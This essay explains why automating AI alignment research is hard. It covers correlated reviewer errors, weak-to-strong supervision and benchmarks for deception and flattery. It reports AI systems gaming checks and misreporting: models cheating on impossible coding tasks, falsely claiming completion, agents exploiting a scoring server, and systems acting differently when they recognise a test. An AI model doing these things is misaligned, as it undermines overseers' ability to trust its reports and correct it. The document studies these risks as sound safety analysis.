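Suppose developers have a 2% chance of wrongly approving each new generation of AI, independently of the others. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 18%. Developers can recover from approving a disappointing model by going back to the previous one, but a single wrong approval can be permanent if the new system can stop them from going back.

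Errors in capabilities research can also stay hidden. A company that rejects a good architecture never sees the model it could have built. But the result is slower progress, and a rival may later show the company what it missed.

### Mistakes that reviewers don't catch

A company might try to solve the alignment problem by having each generation of AI help establish that the next one is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who also work at the AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this plan could fail even if none of the AI systems is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a hidden goal. At each step, the company needs to estimate the probability that the next system is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues think this estimate could look convincing but be badly wrong.

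The first reason is that alignment research includes fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers tends to cancel out random mistakes, but not mistakes that all the reviewers share. Researchers can't directly measure how a very capable system would behave when it could do serious harm, so they rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on small models trained to misbehave. Reviewers then have to judge how much each result reveals about the real system, and most of them may misjudge it in the same way.

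Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned the idea because of Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. They could be wrong for decades because the mistake caused no disaster. A company that wrongly believed its next system was safe might release it before anyone found the error.

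Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to spot than mistakes in human research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model it was meant to catch. Reviewers will also have more research to check, and some of it may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

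The evidence for this is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. In these cases people caught the models misreporting their work, but the argument is about errors that people don't catch. Nobody has measured how often those occur in AI-written alignment research.

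### Ten studies and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues' second reason is that an estimate can be badly overconfident even if every piece of research behind it is sound, because people who combine many results may not notice that the results share the same weakness.

Suppose ten studies look for signs that a new system is scheming and find none. Assume that there was a 50% chance beforehand that the system was scheming, and that each study had a 50% chance of missing a scheming system. If the studies were independent, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming system is about 1 in 1,000, so the probability that the system is scheming falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

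Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study miss a scheming system. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 10%, so the probability of scheming falls only to about 9%, roughly 90 times the first estimate. Another hundred studies built on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

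People can spot some shared weaknesses, such as two studies using the same technique, but others are hard to see. Using AIs as researchers could make the problem worse because copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues note that forecasters also have to combine related judgements, so methods from forecasting may help. The correlated ten-year forecast questions raised a similar problem, since a thousand of them could provide only as much evidence as about 20 independent ones, but evaluators can at least wait for the answers to those questions.

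### What alignment shares with other fields

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that only the final goal of alignment research, safe superintelligence, is unusually hard to verify. People can check whether an alignment paper is technically correct, and whether its method works under its own assumptions, about as easily as in other fields. They can also see whether other researchers build on it. The post's example is the paper that started the sub-field of AI control, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be misaligned. Researchers know the paper was influential, but they still don't know whether it will make a catastrophe less likely.

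Many other fields also wait a long time for final results. A developer can't train an AI on whether its ideas cure Alzheimer's disease, because it can't run a clinical trial before each training update. So the post concludes that alignment is not much worse off than other fields when it comes to training an AI researcher.

Carlsmith makes a similar point about alignment experiments, which he compares to work in biology and physics. He thinks they have some advantages over experiments in those sciences, because researchers can look inside a model, change it and repeat an experiment at computer speed. They also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. He is cautiously optimistic that such experiments could be enough to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and that this AI could then help with the more philosophical parts.

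Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the shared part of the problem. They want AI that can design products, plan business strategies and find treatments for cancer, and all of these require a good way to judge work whose results take a long time to appear. If companies find one, alignment researchers can probably use it too.

This is a good reason to expect progress on everyday alignment research, but the incentive has limits. Companies have a reason to fix faults that users notice, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update. Users can't complain in advance about a fault that appears only once a system could gain from causing harm. Carlsmith also warns that companies may automate capabilities research long before biology or business strategy, so the general solution could arrive after the systems that need it.

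The final goal is only one part of alignment research, but decisions about releasing very capable systems depend on it, and it affects which research is worth doing now. In *TASTE*, experienced safety researchers who scored proposals on their own agreed only slightly more often than chance. The test had no comparison group from another field, so it isn't evidence that alignment researchers disagree more than other researchers do.

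### An alignment problem with a score

Researchers can sometimes turn an alignment problem into one with a measurable outcome. One example is weak-to-strong supervision, the problem used in the experiment where Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap and two human researchers recovered 23%. The aim is to train a strong AI model well using only the fallible answers of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future system more capable than they are.

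Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Each term is a score on the same test. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers. Recovering 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

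The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The weak model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had about an eighth as many parameters as the strong one, Qwen3-4B-Base. So the 97% measured how much of the strong model's accuracy the agents could bring out with poor supervision, not whether the strong model was honest or would act as its developers intended.

The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, were not given the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as many times as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that the agents exploited this. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. On a separate coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge.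 None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

The team then tried the methods on problems the agents hadn't worked on. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 75% on maths but made the coding results worse. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, one method improved the score by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

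Anthropic describes the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it had recovered 78% of the gap, not the top score of 97%. The top-scoring method may therefore never have been tested at that scale. Anthropic also cautions that it tried only one method, with a simple way of scoring answers, so the failure may be due more to the trial than to the idea.

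The experiment shows that AI agents can make rapid progress on an alignment problem when it has a clear score and little is lost by failing. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing good evaluations. But the researchers could calculate this score only because they had the correct answers. People supervising a system more capable than themselves wouldn't have those answers, so they couldn't tell whether they had recovered 97% of the gap or 23%.

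### Ten faults with benchmarks

A follow-up study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used faults that matter more directly. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents' scores came from several public benchmarks for each fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

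The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

When the agents worked on just one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the samples were too small for this check to reject those methods.

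In a trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The trial measured alignment with an audit in which one AI invents situations that might tempt the model to misbehave and then judges what it does. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise this score, so the score may overstate how well aligned the early version was.

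Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities as the faults get harder. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training. A fault that appears only when a model works alone for days would take many long runs to observe, and a fault that nobody has discovered has no benchmark.

### What would narrow the gap

The difference between the two fields would shrink if capabilities researchers lost the chance to try again. One company might not survive the failure of an enormous training run, but its rivals would carry on and could learn from the mistake. An error would be irreversible for everyone if it produced a system that people could no longer correct. A company that let AI direct its capabilities research could make that error without doing any alignment research. Before approving each new model, it would have to ask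 whether the model was safe as well as whether it was better.

The difference would also shrink if alignment researchers had safe, informative tests. The essay *AI safety seems hard to measure* describes the ideal, in which researchers test a system, try another development method if the result is bad, and feel fairly confident if it is good. It argues that research on car safety and AI capabilities mostly works like this, but that apparent success in AI safety can be misleading. A crash test is informative because a car behaves the same way on the test track as on the road, whereas an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. For this reason, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made their larger models more aware of being tested.

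Researchers could also use questions with known answers to test how well people judge work beyond their own ability. Bowkis and colleagues suggest research problems that people solved after an AI model's training data ends, and questions that experts can judge but others can't. In Carlsmith's example, physicists who don't know string theory would try to reproduce recent string theory results with help from an AI that has never seen those results. If they usually succeeded, that would be good evidence that people can supervise work they couldn't have done themselves.

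These experiments still depend on experts who know the answers, so they can't directly test supervision of a system that surpasses every expert. A software-checked proof that a system would never do certain things could avoid that limit, but people would still have to judge whether the proof covered the harms that matter.
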